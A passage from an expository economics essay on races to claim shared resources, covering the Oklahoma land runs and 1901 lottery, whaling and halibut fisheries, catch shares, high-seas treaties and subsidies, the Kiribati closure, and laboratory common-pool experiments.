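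Even by the traditional figures, the 1892 run had barely one person for each farm. The figures below for the runs are rough and include people who wanted town lots. The lottery figure is more reliable because everyone who entered had to register.

| Opening | Reported entrants | Farms on offer | Entrants per farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassigned Lands, 1889 | 50,000 | 12,000 | 4 |
| Cheyenne and Arapaho lands, 1892 | 25,000 | 22,000 | 1.1 |
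| Cherokee Outlet, 1893 | 100,000 | 42,000 | 2.4 |
| Lottery, 1901 | 170,000 | 13,000 | 13 |

### How quickly people claimed the land

Allen and Leonard tested the racing model in *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* (2019). They gathered the dates and locations of more than 73,000 homestead claims from the five runs and the lottery. For each opening they drew a survival curve, which shows the share of land still unclaimed over time. They then used Cox regressions, which medical researchers often use to study how long patients live, to estimate how much a feature such as good soil raised the chance that somebody would claim a vacant piece of land in the next period.

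People claimed better land sooner and moved faster where racing was cheaper. Allen and Leonard's model predicts this, because a racer will spend more on speed when the prize is larger. Allen and Leonard infer that racers used up part of the land's rent by investing in speed.

These results fit the racing model, but they do not show how much the racing wasted. A sole owner would also have settled the best land first, because its rent would have covered the cost of settlement sooner. Measuring the waste would require data on what people spent on horses, travel and camping, or on how much earlier they settled than a sole owner would have.

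The patents also give the year a settler received title, not the year the settler arrived. Allen and Leonard assumed that homesteaders had arrived five years earlier, since they had to live on the land for that long. They argue that people wanted their titles promptly so that they could sell or borrow against their farms. More than a fifth of American homesteaders between 1881 and 1904 even paid extra to get title early. Nannita Daisey, famous for her claim in the 1889 run, received her title in 1895, so the assumption would date her arrival only a year late.

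But settlers had up to two more years to prove they had met the conditions. In the later openings they also owed the government a price per acre, which Congress cancelled only in 1900, so many had a reason to delay taking title. Many homesteaders also gave up. Poulos (2022), in *Gender gaps in frontier entrepreneurship*, cites figures for 1910–19 showing that only about 64% of homestead claims in the United States ended in a patent. If someone raced to a farm in 1893, then abandoned it to a newcomer in 1896, the patent would make the land seem to have been vacant for those three years.

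Allen and Leonard answer that slow paperwork should have delayed titles to good and bad land alike, so it cannot explain why people seem to have claimed good land first. Their answer accounts for delays at the land office but not for failed farms, which were probably more common on bad land. Their comparison with the farm census is a better check, because the census counts operating farms whether or not anyone had title to them.

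Land office figures do not depend on title dates, because an office would count a farm as taken once someone had registered it, even if that person never got a patent. HistoryNet reports that by 1901 only 32 acres were vacant in the Guthrie land district, which covered 1,163,000 acres, and only 58 in the slightly larger Perry district. By then the land offices had had up to twelve years to register people, so these figures do not show that the territory filled in an afternoon.

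### What the lottery saved

Ethan Allen Hitchcock, the secretary of the interior in 1901, wanted to end what he called "the old method of wild scramble". More than two million acres of Kiowa, Comanche, Apache and Wichita land were about to open, and the government decided to hold a lottery for most of the farms.

Adults who headed a household and did not already own more than 160 acres could enter the 1901 lottery. They had to register in person at El Reno or at Fort Sill, near Lawton. Officials put the names in envelopes and drew 6,500 from each of two large hoppers. Over about 60 days, the winners chose their farms in the order of the draw, and they had to live on the land to get title. Poulos reports that about 170,000 people registered for 13,000 farms.

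*The Costs of Free Land* (Bohanon and Coelho, 1998) is the main attempt to measure what the land runs and the lottery cost. Bohanon and Coelho built one model for both and compared it with evidence from Oklahoma. They concluded that entrants lost some, if not all, of the benefit of the free land in the effort to get it, and that the real costs of the runs and the lottery differed. They valued uncultivated land in the lottery at an average of $3.10 an acre, or $496 for a farm, about a year's income in the territory.

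Each entrant had one chance in thirteen of winning, so registering was worth about $38, or four weeks' income. Someone who lived near El Reno could enter for the price of a short ride, which left most of that value. Someone from farther away paid for a train, food and lodging and lost several days' work. If the average entrant spent $15, the 170,000 entrants together spent about $2.6 million, or 40% of what the farms were worth. If they spent $38 each, they spent as much as the farms were worth.

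The lottery could therefore waste as much as a run, but it was less likely to, because entrants only had to pay for the trip and could not improve their chances by spending more. Racers in a run had a reason to buy faster horses than their rivals. The lottery also drew far more entrants per farm than any run, because people without a good horse had as much chance as anyone else.

Economists also disagreed about what the comparison should include. Campbell's *Comment on Bohanon and Coelho* (1999) offered what Maguire and Wiederholt call an entrepreneurial theory of why the government opened the territory. If boomers and businesses helped bring about the opening, they spent some of their money and effort before the run began, during a decade of lobbying and illegal settlement. A lottery might not reduce that spending, because people would still have reason to press for an opening.

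In a reply that year, Bohanon and Coelho drew on economic theories of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. One of these, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage's 1948 theory, tries to explain why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. If people enjoyed a gamble, or especially valued a small chance of becoming landowners, they might willingly spend more than $38 to enter, and the waste in dollars would overstate how much worse off they felt. Some farms next to Lawton were also worth far more than the average, and newspapers valued the best at $20,000 to $40,000.

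The lottery also gave each winner a turn to choose, which removed the reason to sneak in early or fight over who had got there first. But winners had to choose a farm within about two months and, like the winners of a run, move to it, so they could not wait until farming was worthwhile. The sealed-bid sale of 1906, in an area called the Big Pasture, allocated land by how much people bid instead of by speed or luck.

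The choice between a run and a lottery may also have affected who got the farms, though the evidence is thin. In Payne County in 1890, about 22% of households were men living alone, compared with 2.5% in the rural Midwest ten years earlier. Men without families could travel faster, but they may simply have been more willing to move to a new settlement. Women headed about 4% of the county's households. In the 1901 lottery, some 10,000 women registered at El Reno alone, or about 6% of all entrants. Most married women could not take part in either a run or the lottery, because only heads of households were eligible.

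### Settling land to keep it

The Kiowa had not agreed to sell the land the government gave away in 1901. A federal commission negotiated with them in the early 1890s, and when they refused its terms, it took an altered agreement with forged signatures back to Washington. Even with the forgeries, the document had at least 21 fewer signatures than an earlier treaty required. Congress ratified it anyway in 1900. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop the opening, but the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1903, more than a year after lottery winners had begun choosing and settling farms.

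Allen and Leonard (2024), in *Late Homesteading*, argue that the government often used settlers to make this kind of seizure permanent. Allen had earlier defended homesteading as a way to secure land against armed rivals. By the 1890s the United States had no serious armed rival in the West, yet 63% of the homesteads in their data on 16 western states date from after 1895.

They argue that the government now feared losing the land in court. Once thousands of families had built houses, barns and roads, a judge was unlikely to send them away, and a Native nation that won its case would probably receive only money. Selling the land to investors would have given the government less protection, because investors could leave it empty, while homesteaders had to live on it.

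To test this, Allen and Leonard used an 1899 government survey of land transfers from Native nations. They classed a transfer as "ceded" if both sides seemed to have agreed to an exchange, and as "taken" if, for example, the government had acted alone, paid nothing or ignored open opposition. They matched the transfers with land patents to within a square mile and allowed for differences in soil, terrain and distance from railways.

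After 1895, plots on land the government had taken were 8.4 percentage points more likely than other plots to go to homesteaders rather than cash buyers. Overall, about 78% of such plots went to homesteaders. Among homesteads, those on taken land were 21 points more likely to date from after 1895. Neither immigration nor federal irrigation projects explained the pattern, although the 8.4-point difference fell to 5.6 points and became less certain when the test allowed for both.

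It is harder to show that the government planned this. A doubtful title makes land worth less, and few people would pay $1.25 an acre for land worth under a dollar. Homesteaders would then get most of the doubtful land even if no official had thought about lawsuits. Allen and Leonard include this effect in their theory, but because of it, the pattern in the patents alone cannot show what officials intended.

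There is some other evidence. When the government sold surplus reservation land, it often required buyers to live there as homesteaders did, which is hard to explain if it only wanted money. In 1912 officials published a map of the places in Montana where people could claim double-sized homesteads, and 84% of that area was land the government had taken. This evidence is weaker because the government had taken so much of Montana.

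Later court cases fit the theory well. In *Solem v. Bartlett* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that the arrival of many settlers could reduce a reservation in practice even if the law had not clearly done so. Settling the land quickly had strengthened a weak claim to it, whether or not officials had planned this in 1900.

### Opening dates and uneven land

Setting a date in advance kept most people from settling early. Boomers had wanted the Unassigned Lands throughout the 1880s, and without soldiers to remove them, they would have taken the best farms years before 1889. But the delay did not preserve the land's value for whoever received it.

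The earlier settling example shows why. A secure owner would settle that plot in year 53.6, when it is worth $250 and costs $100 to settle. Suppose a government keeps everyone out until then and holds a run. Nobody settles too early, but the winner gains $150, so identical racers will spend up to $150 between them on horses, travel and waiting at the line. If they spend all of it, they lose as much as they would have lost by settling in year 23.1. Waiting longer to hold the run increases the winner's gain and makes people race harder for it.

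The same example can explain why Oklahoma had both stampedes and empty land. If the government opens the plot in year 40, it is worth $166, and people will race for the $66 left after the $100 cost of settling. A plot with half the rent is worth only $83 that year, so it stays empty for about six more years, until it is worth $100. Average numbers of people and farms are therefore a poor guide to how fierce a race will be, because people can compete hard for the tenth of the land that has water and a railway even when land is plentiful overall.

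People also knew where the good land was. They had about a month's notice of the runs in 1889 and 1893, and surveyors had already mapped the farms. Before the lottery winners began choosing in 1901, newspapers printed estimates of what the best lots were worth. Such information saves people useless searching, but it also sends them all to the same places. Advance notice gives them time to buy horses and, if they are willing to cheat, to pick a hiding place.

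A pause on claiming a resource would have a similar weakness if the parties knew when it would end but had not agreed how to divide the resource afterwards. They would have strong reason to spend the pause preparing for the race. Oklahoma's start line also depended on an army that could remove people who crossed it early and courts that could take their farms away years later.

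## Catch data and natural experiments: the race for fish

Someone who won a farm in the Oklahoma land runs did not have to race for it again, but fishing crews have to race every season, and the race can deplete the stock. Under the traditional rule of capture, as Johnston (2005) describes it, anyone may use a publicly owned resource for free, so a crew that leaves young cod to grow is leaving them for other boats.

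Managers record what boats catch and when, which makes these races easier to measure than the ones for land.

### Antarctic whaling under a shared limit

In December 1946 fifteen governments signed a convention that set up the International Whaling Commission. It limited the Antarctic catch to 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. One unit equaled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Nobody divided the total among countries or ships. Each expedition reported its catch every week to an office in Norway, which predicted when the fleets would reach the limit and told them all when to stop.

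A company could increase its share of the catch only by killing whales faster than the others. In the 1946–47 season, 15 factory ships and about 130 catcher boats hunted for around four months. Five years later, 19 factory ships and more than 260 catchers reached the catch limit in 64 days. In 1955–56, the fleet reached it in 58 days. Twice as many boats were working about half as long for roughly the same catch, and their owners had to pay for them all year.

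The blue whale unit also gave gunners a reason to shoot the rarest animals, because a blue whale counted for as much as two fin whales but took only one chase. The biologist Trevor Branch and colleagues estimated in 2004 that the number of Antarctic blue whales fell from about 239,000 before whaling to about 360 in 1973. Whalers killed most of them before 1946, while there were still few limits, and the shared limit then failed to stop the collapse.

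In 1962 the five countries with Antarctic fleets agreed on national shares of the catch: 33% for Japan, 32% for Norway, 20% for the Soviet Union, 9% for Britain and 6% for the Netherlands. This gave companies less reason to hurry. Japan bought British and Dutch ships partly for the quotas that came with them. But the total limit was still far too high to protect any whales. In 1962–63 it was 15,000 units, and the fleets could find only about 11,300.

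Colin Clark, a mathematician, argued in 1973 that even a sole owner might have hunted whales to extinction. A whale population grows by only a few percent a year. If other investments earn more than that, and the last whales are still cheap enough to hunt, an owner could profit by killing them all and investing the proceeds. An impatient owner may therefore use up a resource even when secure ownership removes the fear of rivals.

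### Two-day halibut seasons

Canada and the United States set up a commission in 1923 to manage Pacific halibut. It was much better than the whaling commission at keeping the total catch within what the stock could sustain, so the halibut survived the race that followed. The fishery still wasted a great deal of money because everyone was racing for a part of that total.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the catch limit is 30 million pounds and 1,500 boats can each land 10,000 pounds a day. The season lasts two days and each boat lands 20,000 pounds. If one owner doubles a boat's fishing power, that boat lands nearly 40,000 pounds. If all the owners do it, the season lasts one day and each boat still lands only 20,000 pounds, despite having twice the fishing power.

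Alaskan crews fished day and night during an opening, whatever the weather, because missing it could mean losing much of a year's income. They sometimes set more line than they could haul in before the opening ended, and the abandoned hooks kept killing fish. Processors received most of the year's halibut within a few days and had to freeze it, although fresh halibut sold for more.

Canada gave its halibut boats individual quotas in 1991, four years before the United States did. The season in British Columbia went from six days in 1990 to more than 200 the next year, while boats in Alaska kept racing through openings of a day or so. When Alaska adopted quotas in 1995, its season grew to about eight months. Both fleets caught the same species under the same commission, so it is hard to think of another explanation for why each season lengthened in the year its quotas began. In British Columbia,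 the share of the catch sold fresh rose from less than half to more than nine-tenths. In *Rights-Based Management of Tuna Fisheries*, Libecap (2006) cites the gains from halibut quotas in this region as a reason to consider similar rights for tuna.

### Catch shares in other fisheries

Halibut quotas are a form of catch share, a guaranteed portion of a fishery's permitted catch. The owner can take this portion in any week of the season and so does not need to fish before others do.

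Halibut was such an extreme case that it might have been a poor guide to other fisheries. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) tested whether catch shares lengthened seasons in 39 United States fisheries, including Atlantic cod, sea scallops and red snapper. They paired each one with a similar fishery that had not adopted catch shares and compared the two before and after the change, which helps separate the policy's effect from that of a bad winter or a change in fish prices. They found strong evidence of longer seasons, both when they pooled all the fisheries and when they combined separate estimates for each pair. Smith called this the first "broad systematic evidence" that catch shares slow the race, according to Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017).

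The exceptions included fisheries where boats caught several species and crews hurried to catch the less valuable ones so that they could take more care over the rest. The study also left out fisheries without monthly catch data, such as Alaskan crab, and state-managed fisheries, such as Alaskan salmon. The 39 fisheries were not a random sample, and managers may have been more willing to adopt catch shares where the race was worst, so the effect might be smaller in a fishery with a milder race.

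A longer season is good evidence that boats have stopped racing. *Slowing the race to fish*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, describes the race as leading owners to spend too much on boats, so slowing it should also save money. A longer season is weaker evidence that the fish are better off. In 2008 Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham compared more than 11,000 fisheries worldwide and found that by 2003 those with individual quotas were about half as likely to have collapsed as those without. But Timothy Essington's 2010 study of North American catch shares found that stocks and catches became steadier from year to year without becoming larger on average. The most likely reason for the difference is that catch shares affect when boats fish, while the total catch limit determines how many fish are left, and many American fisheries already had such a limit.

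Catch shares also make some people worse off. Iceland introduced them for cod and other fish in 1984, after the cod stock fell to a critical level. *Assessing the Impact of Policy Changes in the Icelandic Cod Fishery* reports that the quotas made fishing more efficient and helped the stock, but Icelanders have argued about them ever since, because fewer people now own them and some fishing towns were harmed.

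### Fishing for a catch record

Although catch shares save so much money, *Open-Access Losses and Delay in the Assignment of Property Rights* finds that governments usually create such rights late, after a lot of waste, and rely until then on uniform rules such as closed seasons. One reason is that fishers with better skills or knowledge of the best places can still earn a good living under open access, as *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources* explains. They may want more money to give that up than struggling fishers could afford to pay them.

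Managers often win these people over by giving them larger quotas. Iceland based its first quotas on each vessel's past catches. But anyone who expects such a rule has a reason to catch more fish before it takes effect.

Suppose a boat's permanent quota will equal its average catch over five years. An extra tonne in one of those years adds 0.2 tonnes a year to the quota. If fish bring a profit of $500 a tonne and the owner discounts future income at 5%, the extra quota is worth $2,000. The owner would therefore be willing to lose almost that much to catch the extra tonne. If every boat does the same, none increases its share, and there are fewer fish left to divide.

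People who catch fish at a loss to gain a right to later catches are engaged in an unusually pure form of anticipatory claiming. The incentive is easy to document, but its effect on catches is much harder to measure. *Resource allocation in transboundary tuna fisheries* reports that in 1995 the commission for southern bluefin tuna agreed on criteria for giving quotas to new members, largely past catches and conservation concerns. The likely newcomers, including Indonesia, South Korea and Taiwan, were already fishing for the tuna outside the agreement. A country that had kept its boats at home to protect the tuna would have had a weaker case for a quota.

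Iceland's catch of Atlantic mackerel rose from about 4,000 tonnes in 2006 to more than 150,000 in 2011. Iceland was setting its own limits while it argued with Norway and the European Union about a permanent share, and a large catch strengthened its position. But the mackerel had just moved into Icelandic waters in large numbers, and Icelandic boats would have wanted to catch them even if there had been no negotiation. The catch figures don't show how much each reason contributed to the increase.

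The Alaskan halibut managers weakened the incentive by counting only past catches. The quota plan they approved in December 1991 based each owner's share on the best five years from 1984 to 1990. By then, nobody could get a larger share by catching more fish. Owners who guessed in the late 1980s that quotas were coming could still have gained, so backdating works best when the qualifying years end before people start to expect quotas. American fishery managers often publish a "control date" for this purpose, warning that they may ignore later catches if they ever divide the fishery.

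### Claiming the sea out to 200 miles

Governments also claimed the fishing grounds themselves. In June 1947 Chile claimed the sea out to 200 nautical miles, and Peru did the same that August. Ann Hollick's 1977 history of these claims traces the Chilean one to a local whaling company that wanted protection from the foreign fleets returning to the Antarctic after the war. Few other governments accepted the claims at first. In 1954 the Peruvian navy enforced Peru's claim by seizing part of the shipowner Aristotle Onassis's whaling fleet and demanding a fine of $3 million.

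Iceland extended its fishing limits to 12 miles in 1958, 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975. Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers each time and eventually gave way. In 1977 Canada, Norway, the United States and the European Community began to enforce 200-mile limits, although the United Nations conference negotiating the rules did not finish its treaty until 1982. Waiting for the treaty would have left foreign fleets free to fish for another five years. Fleets shut out of each new zone also moved to other countries' coasts, which gave those countries a reason to hurry.

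As in Africa, the first claims came well before governments agreed on a general rule, and the rule mostly confirmed those claims. Fishing zones were easier to agree on because nearly every coastal country gained one. The main losers were the few countries with large distant-water fleets, and most of them had long coasts of their own. The zones cover more than a third of the ocean and most of the best fishing grounds.

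A 200-mile zone lets one government stop a race for fish, but doesn't stop it automatically. Canada pushed most foreign boats off the Newfoundland cod grounds in 1977 and then helped its own fleet expand, and the cod still collapsed fifteen years later.

Fleets also moved into the high seas between national zones. The American and Soviet zones surrounded one such area in the middle of the Bering Sea, known as the Donut Hole. Boats from several countries caught about 1.4 million tonnes of pollock there in 1989. By 1992 they could find only about 10,000 tonnes. The governments suspended fishing there in 1993, and pollock have never recovered enough for the fishery to reopen.

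### The high seas and the subsidies

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published its latest main fisheries report in June 2026. It classed 62.4% of stocks worldwide as biologically sustainable, down from 64.5% in its previous assessment, according to MSC (2026), an organisation that certifies fisheries. The FAO changed its method and added more stocks, which may explain part of the fall. Wyke (2026), in *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*, stresses the gap between well-managed fisheries, where stocks tend to be healthy, and the rest.

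These figures include coastal waters. On the high seas, the condition of stocks varies by species. The FAO's 2025 review found 87% of assessed stocks of tuna and similar species at sustainable levels, according to Down To Earth's *UNOC3*, but deep-sea species and migratory sharks under heavy pressure. An FAO official credited the tuna result to the regional organisations through which governments manage tuna together. In 2010, Sarika Cullis-Suzuki and Daniel Pauly had judged that two-thirds of the high-seas stocks under such organisations were depleted or overfished. The two figures cover different species and use different methods, so comparing them can't show how much stocks have improved. The tuna result does show that governments can sometimes limit fishing in waters that none of them owns.

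The usual open-access model predicts that boats will keep arriving until they make no profit. On much of the high seas, fishing has gone past that point. In a 2018 study, Enric Sala and colleagues used satellite tracking of more than 3,600 vessels to estimate that high-seas boats earned $7.6 billion a year and spent between $6.2 billion and $8 billion. Governments gave these fleets about $4.2 billion in subsidies. Without subsidies, and at the wages owners were paying, as much as 54% of the high-seas fishing grounds would have been unprofitable.

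The earlier fishery example shows how a subsidy can do this. Under open access, 40 boats fished, each costing 60 to run, and together they caught fish worth 2,400. If the government pays 10 towards the cost of each boat, 50 boats will fish. They will catch fish worth 2,500 but cost 3,000 to run, including the subsidy. The owners will still make no profit, and the public will have paid 500 to increase the value of the catch by 100, while the fish stock shrinks.

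Rashid Sumaila and colleagues estimated in 2019 that governments spent $35.4 billion a year on fishing subsidies, of which $22.2 billion increased the capacity to fish. In 2023 Daniel Skerritt and colleagues estimated that between 20% and 37% of such harmful subsidies supported fishing outside the paying country's own waters. Governments subsidize fishing for several reasons, including jobs in fishing ports and cheap food. Another reason may be to keep a presence on distant grounds in case they are later divided, but the spending figures do not show whether this is so, and a subsidy introduced to support jobs would have the same effect on the fish.

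### The rush before a closure

The closest test of early claiming at sea comes from Kiribati, an island country in the central Pacific. On 1 January 2015 it closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, about 408,000 square kilometres of ocean, to commercial fishing. In *The blue paradox*, McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019) asked whether crews fished harder there once they expected the closure.

The study used satellite estimates of daily fishing hours from 2012 to 2016. The comparison area was the waters around Kiribati's other two island groups, the Line and Gilbert Islands, which were 500 to 1,000 kilometres away, had mostly the same tuna species and were under the same government. The study used Google searches to date the first public talk of a full closure to September 2013.

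Until then, fishing in the two areas followed nearly the same path. Afterwards it rose in the Phoenix Islands, by 130% according to McDermott and colleagues, but not in the comparison waters. The gap lasted until the closure, when fishing in the protected area fell almost to zero. The extra fishing before the closure equalled the fishing that the ban prevented in its first year and a half.

The result is puzzling under open access, because boats should already have been fishing until no profit was left. An announced closure should change the behaviour only of people who had been limiting their fishing. McDermott and colleagues suggest three reasons why some had been. The stock may not yet have settled at its open-access level. Kiribati sold licences and took part in a regional scheme that limited fishing days for some boats, so access was not fully open. Fleets that knew the area well may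 also have had it partly to themselves. Each fleet's fishing grew roughly in proportion to what it had done there before, which fits the last explanation but does not prove it.

Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018), in *Unraveling the blue paradox*, reject the finding and attribute the surge to a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They say that fishing also rose in several countries' zones and on the high seas. Their explanation is plausible because skipjack tuna move east in an El Niño, particularly into the Phoenix Islands region, as *Evidence and patterns of tuna spawning* describes. If more tuna arrive there than around the other islands, the comparison waters cannot be used to estimate what would have happened without the closure.

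But the gap in fishing opened in late 2013, and the strong El Niño did not develop until 2015, though parts of the ocean were already warm in 2014. McDermott and colleagues also got much the same result when they adjusted for sea temperature in each area. Temperature is only a rough guide to where tuna are, so this check does not rule out an effect from El Niño. Boats probably did rush in to some extent, but the 130% figure could include a good deal of fishing that would have happened anyway.

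Lynham (2022), in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, looked for the same effect in the Atlantic. President Obama created a protected area off Massachusetts on 15 September 2016, and the ban on most commercial fishing began two months later. Tuna boats appeared there during those two months, although none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. Fishing was good in the whole area that autumn, and Lynham found a similar increase in the waters just outside, so the boats' arrival was not evidence of a rush to beat the ban.

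Lynham's study is a useful warning about surges that seem to follow an announcement, but it is only weak evidence against the Kiribati result. The Atlantic area was about a thirtieth the size of the Kiribati one. The three fleets he studied did more than 99% of their fishing elsewhere, so they had little to lose from the closure and little reason to hurry. They did not rush back when President Trump reopened the area in 2020. The fleets also had only two months to change plans, and the main squid and mackerel seasons fell outside that period.

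McDermott and colleagues also estimated what would happen if governments announced reserves covering 30% of every major fishing region and boats everywhere reacted as they had in Kiribati. The share of the world's fisheries with too much fishing would temporarily rise from 65% to 72%. That is a lot to infer from one disputed case. More modestly, they advise governments to spend less time designing a closure after people have heard about it. But a government that moves quickly has less time to consult the people it will exclude.

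Governments can also be tempted to end a closure. Fishing licences brought in 39.5% of Kiribati's national income in an average year between 2006 and 2015. In 2021 its government announced it would reopen the Phoenix Islands to commercial fishing.

### The treaties as they stand in late 2026

Under the High Seas Treaty, governments can create protected areas in waters that no country controls. They must also assess the environmental effects of new activities there and share benefits from the genetic material of marine life. The treaty reached the 60 ratifications it needed on 19 September 2025 and entered into force on 17 January 2026 (High Seas Alliance, *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*). It had 100 parties by 23 September 2026, with Germany, Canada and Australia among the latest to join (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026). Nigeria followed in November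 (allAfrica, *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN*, 2026).

The parties will hold their first conference in New York in January 2027, so they have not yet created any protected areas. Countries that join too late cannot vote there, and Walters (2026) expects South Africa to be one of them (*SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas*).

The treaty does not divide up the fish, because regional organisations still set most high-seas catch limits and the treaty's parties must not undermine those organisations. A proposal for a protected area must also go through scientific review and public consultation before the parties decide on it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a three-quarters vote. Fleets will therefore hear about each closure long in advance. If McDermott and colleagues are right, some boats will fish harder in the meantime, unless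 the regional organisation limits fishing in the area while the parties deliberate.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted its fisheries subsidies agreement in June 2022. The agreement bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional organisation manages. It came into force on 15 September 2025, once two-thirds of members had accepted it, according to the WTO's *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*.

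The agreement leaves out the more general subsidies that help fleets grow too large. Members have been discussing those since 2001 and are due to restart formal negotiations in 2027. Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) predicts that payments for distant-water fishing will be a major issue. It also reports that 42 members, which together take almost a fifth of the world's sea catch, have not ratified the 2022 agreement. One of them is Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation, which argues that the new talks violate the law of the sea. India and Indonesia want assurances that a deal would not harm small-scale fishers, according to SeafoodSource's *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies*.

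Part of this dispute is about the order in which countries developed. Those that subsidised large fleets decades ago already have the boats, so a ban on new subsidies could preserve their lead. Exempting latecomers would be fairer to them but would allow more boats to chase the same fish. If members have not agreed on the wider rules by 15 September 2029, the 2022 agreement will lapse unless they vote to keep it. This deadline was meant to push members to finish, but a government that dislikes both sets of rules could use it to block the new ones and end the old ones by stalling.

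### When an announcement starts a race

In whaling and halibut fishing, a limit on the total catch made the race faster, because each boat had to catch what it could before the season closed. Guaranteed shares of the catch removed that reason to hurry, and they worked best for halibut, where the limit was low enough and managers enforced it. A 200-mile zone helped only if the government that claimed it then controlled its own boats.

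Announcing a rule in advance is riskier when people can still profit from taking the resource before the rule begins, and riskier still if the rule will reward whoever has taken the most. A manager can avoid rewarding a last-minute rush by counting only catches made before the announcement, but once a fishery is busy, it is difficult to prevent people from fishing at a profit until the rule begins.

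A closure is easier to announce before anyone has started fishing. In 2018 the European Union and nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed to keep commercial fishing out of the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean, an area of about 2.8 million square kilometres. Melting ice was beginning to open the area in summer, but nobody was fishing there commercially or knew whether there were enough fish to make it worthwhile. The announcement set off no rush because there was no profitable fishery to enter.

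That agreement came into force in 2021 and lasts for an initial sixteen years, while the parties study the ecosystem together. It then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects. The parties have not agreed on how to divide the fish if they decide to open the area to fishing.

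## Controlled experiments: people and AI agents sharing a resource

The Kiribati fishing study is hard to interpret because an El Niño developed around the time of the ban. In a laboratory, researchers can change the size of a resource, the number of people sharing it or the rules one at a time. They also set the payoffs, so they know how much a group could have earned and can measure how much it wasted.

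### Eight students and a shared investment

Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) tested Gordon's argument that people who share a resource will use it until it yields no surplus. They published the main results in 1990, and their design became standard.

Eight students each received 10 tokens a round. A token earned 5 cents in a private investment. In the shared investment, *E* tokens from the whole group earned *23E − 0.25E²* cents, which the students divided in proportion to the tokens each had put in. The group's surplus, after subtracting what those tokens could have earned privately, was *18E − 0.25E²* cents. It peaked at 324 cents, when the group put in 36 tokens, and fell to zero at 72. If each student chose the most profitable investment given what the others did, the group would put in 64 tokens and earn a surplus of 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum.

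Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2014), in *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource*, recalculated the results. Groups kept 52% of the possible surplus in the first five rounds and about 36% after that. In other sessions, each student had 25 tokens, which shouldn't have mattered because nobody was expected to invest more than about eight. But for the first ten rounds, these groups did worse than if they had put nothing into the shared investment, and they took until rounds 16 to 20 to reach 34%. Giving people more capacity than they needed led them to waste more while they were learning, even though the resource was the same.

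The theory predicts group totals better than individual behavior. EconPort, an economics teaching site, notes that students put in different amounts, whereas the simplest version of the theory predicts equal amounts.

Other experiments let the resource run out. In *Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources* (Walker and Gardner, 1992), heavier use raised the chance that the resource would disappear and end the session. In one version, groups could have made nearly the maximum profit at no risk, but they did not settle on that safe level of use. In the riskier version, every group destroyed the resource, usually quickly. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* found that to manage a resource well, groups needed both fast regrowth and enough members willing to follow a costly rule.

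### What talking achieves

In the next experiments, students could talk before each round but could not make binding agreements. Buckley and colleagues compared these sessions with their own, in which twelve students with 28 tokens each used a computer chat window instead of meeting face to face. The table shows the share of the possible surplus that groups kept.

| Group | Without talking | First five rounds with talking | Next five | Last five |
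|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 students, 10 tokens each | 27% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| 8 students, 25 tokens each | −12% | 71% | 79% | 62% |
| 12 students, 28 tokens each, by chat | 27% | 65% | 46% | 39% |

Talking solved the problem completely for groups whose members had 10 tokens each. It helped less when members had 25 tokens each, probably because one cheat could do more damage. If seven students keep to an average of 4.5 tokens, an eighth who does the same earns a surplus of about 40 cents. A cheat with 10 tokens can earn 76 cents and leave each of the others with 34. A cheat with 25 tokens does best by putting in about 20, which earns 102 cents and leaves each of the others with 23.

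The results for the chat groups are harder to explain. These groups had more members, who could not see one another, and each student had 29 possible choices instead of 11. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the number of choices may have mattered, because with so many choices, a small change has little effect on anyone's earnings. Each row of the table also covers only four to six groups.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, added penalties by letting students, who had 25 tokens each, pay a fee to fine someone else. They found that groups with neither talk nor penalties earned 21% of the possible surplus. Penalties alone raised this to 37%, but only 9% was left after fees and fines. Groups that talked once and then chose to have penalties earned 93%, and still had 90% after those costs because they rarely needed to fine anyone. Groups that talked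 once and decided against penalties earned 56%. Some of that gap may reflect the kind of group that chooses penalties, since the experimenters didn't assign the choice at random.

In a later test, reported in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) found that letting people punish one another raised neither cooperation nor the yield. Letting people talk has had more consistent results, at least in small groups whose members can't do much harm by cheating.

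### Asking for more when the size is unknown

People who claim land or fish early often do not know how much there is. In *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players*, Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman (1990) asked groups of five to make private requests from a pool of points. If the requests added up to no more than the pool, everyone received what they asked for; otherwise, they all received nothing. The pool averaged 500 points, but in some rounds its size could fall anywhere within a range the players knew.

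The theory predicts these requests for players who care only about their average earnings:

| Size of the pool | Each player's request | Chance that the pool is big enough | Request that would be best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 500 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 250 to 750 | 125 | 25% | 75 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 167 | 17% | 100 |

People asked for more from the shared pool as the range of its possible sizes widened. They also overestimated its size and expected others to ask for more. Mantilla (2018) concludes in *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas*, a review of 33 studies, that people were trying to earn more, not to punish others for being greedy.

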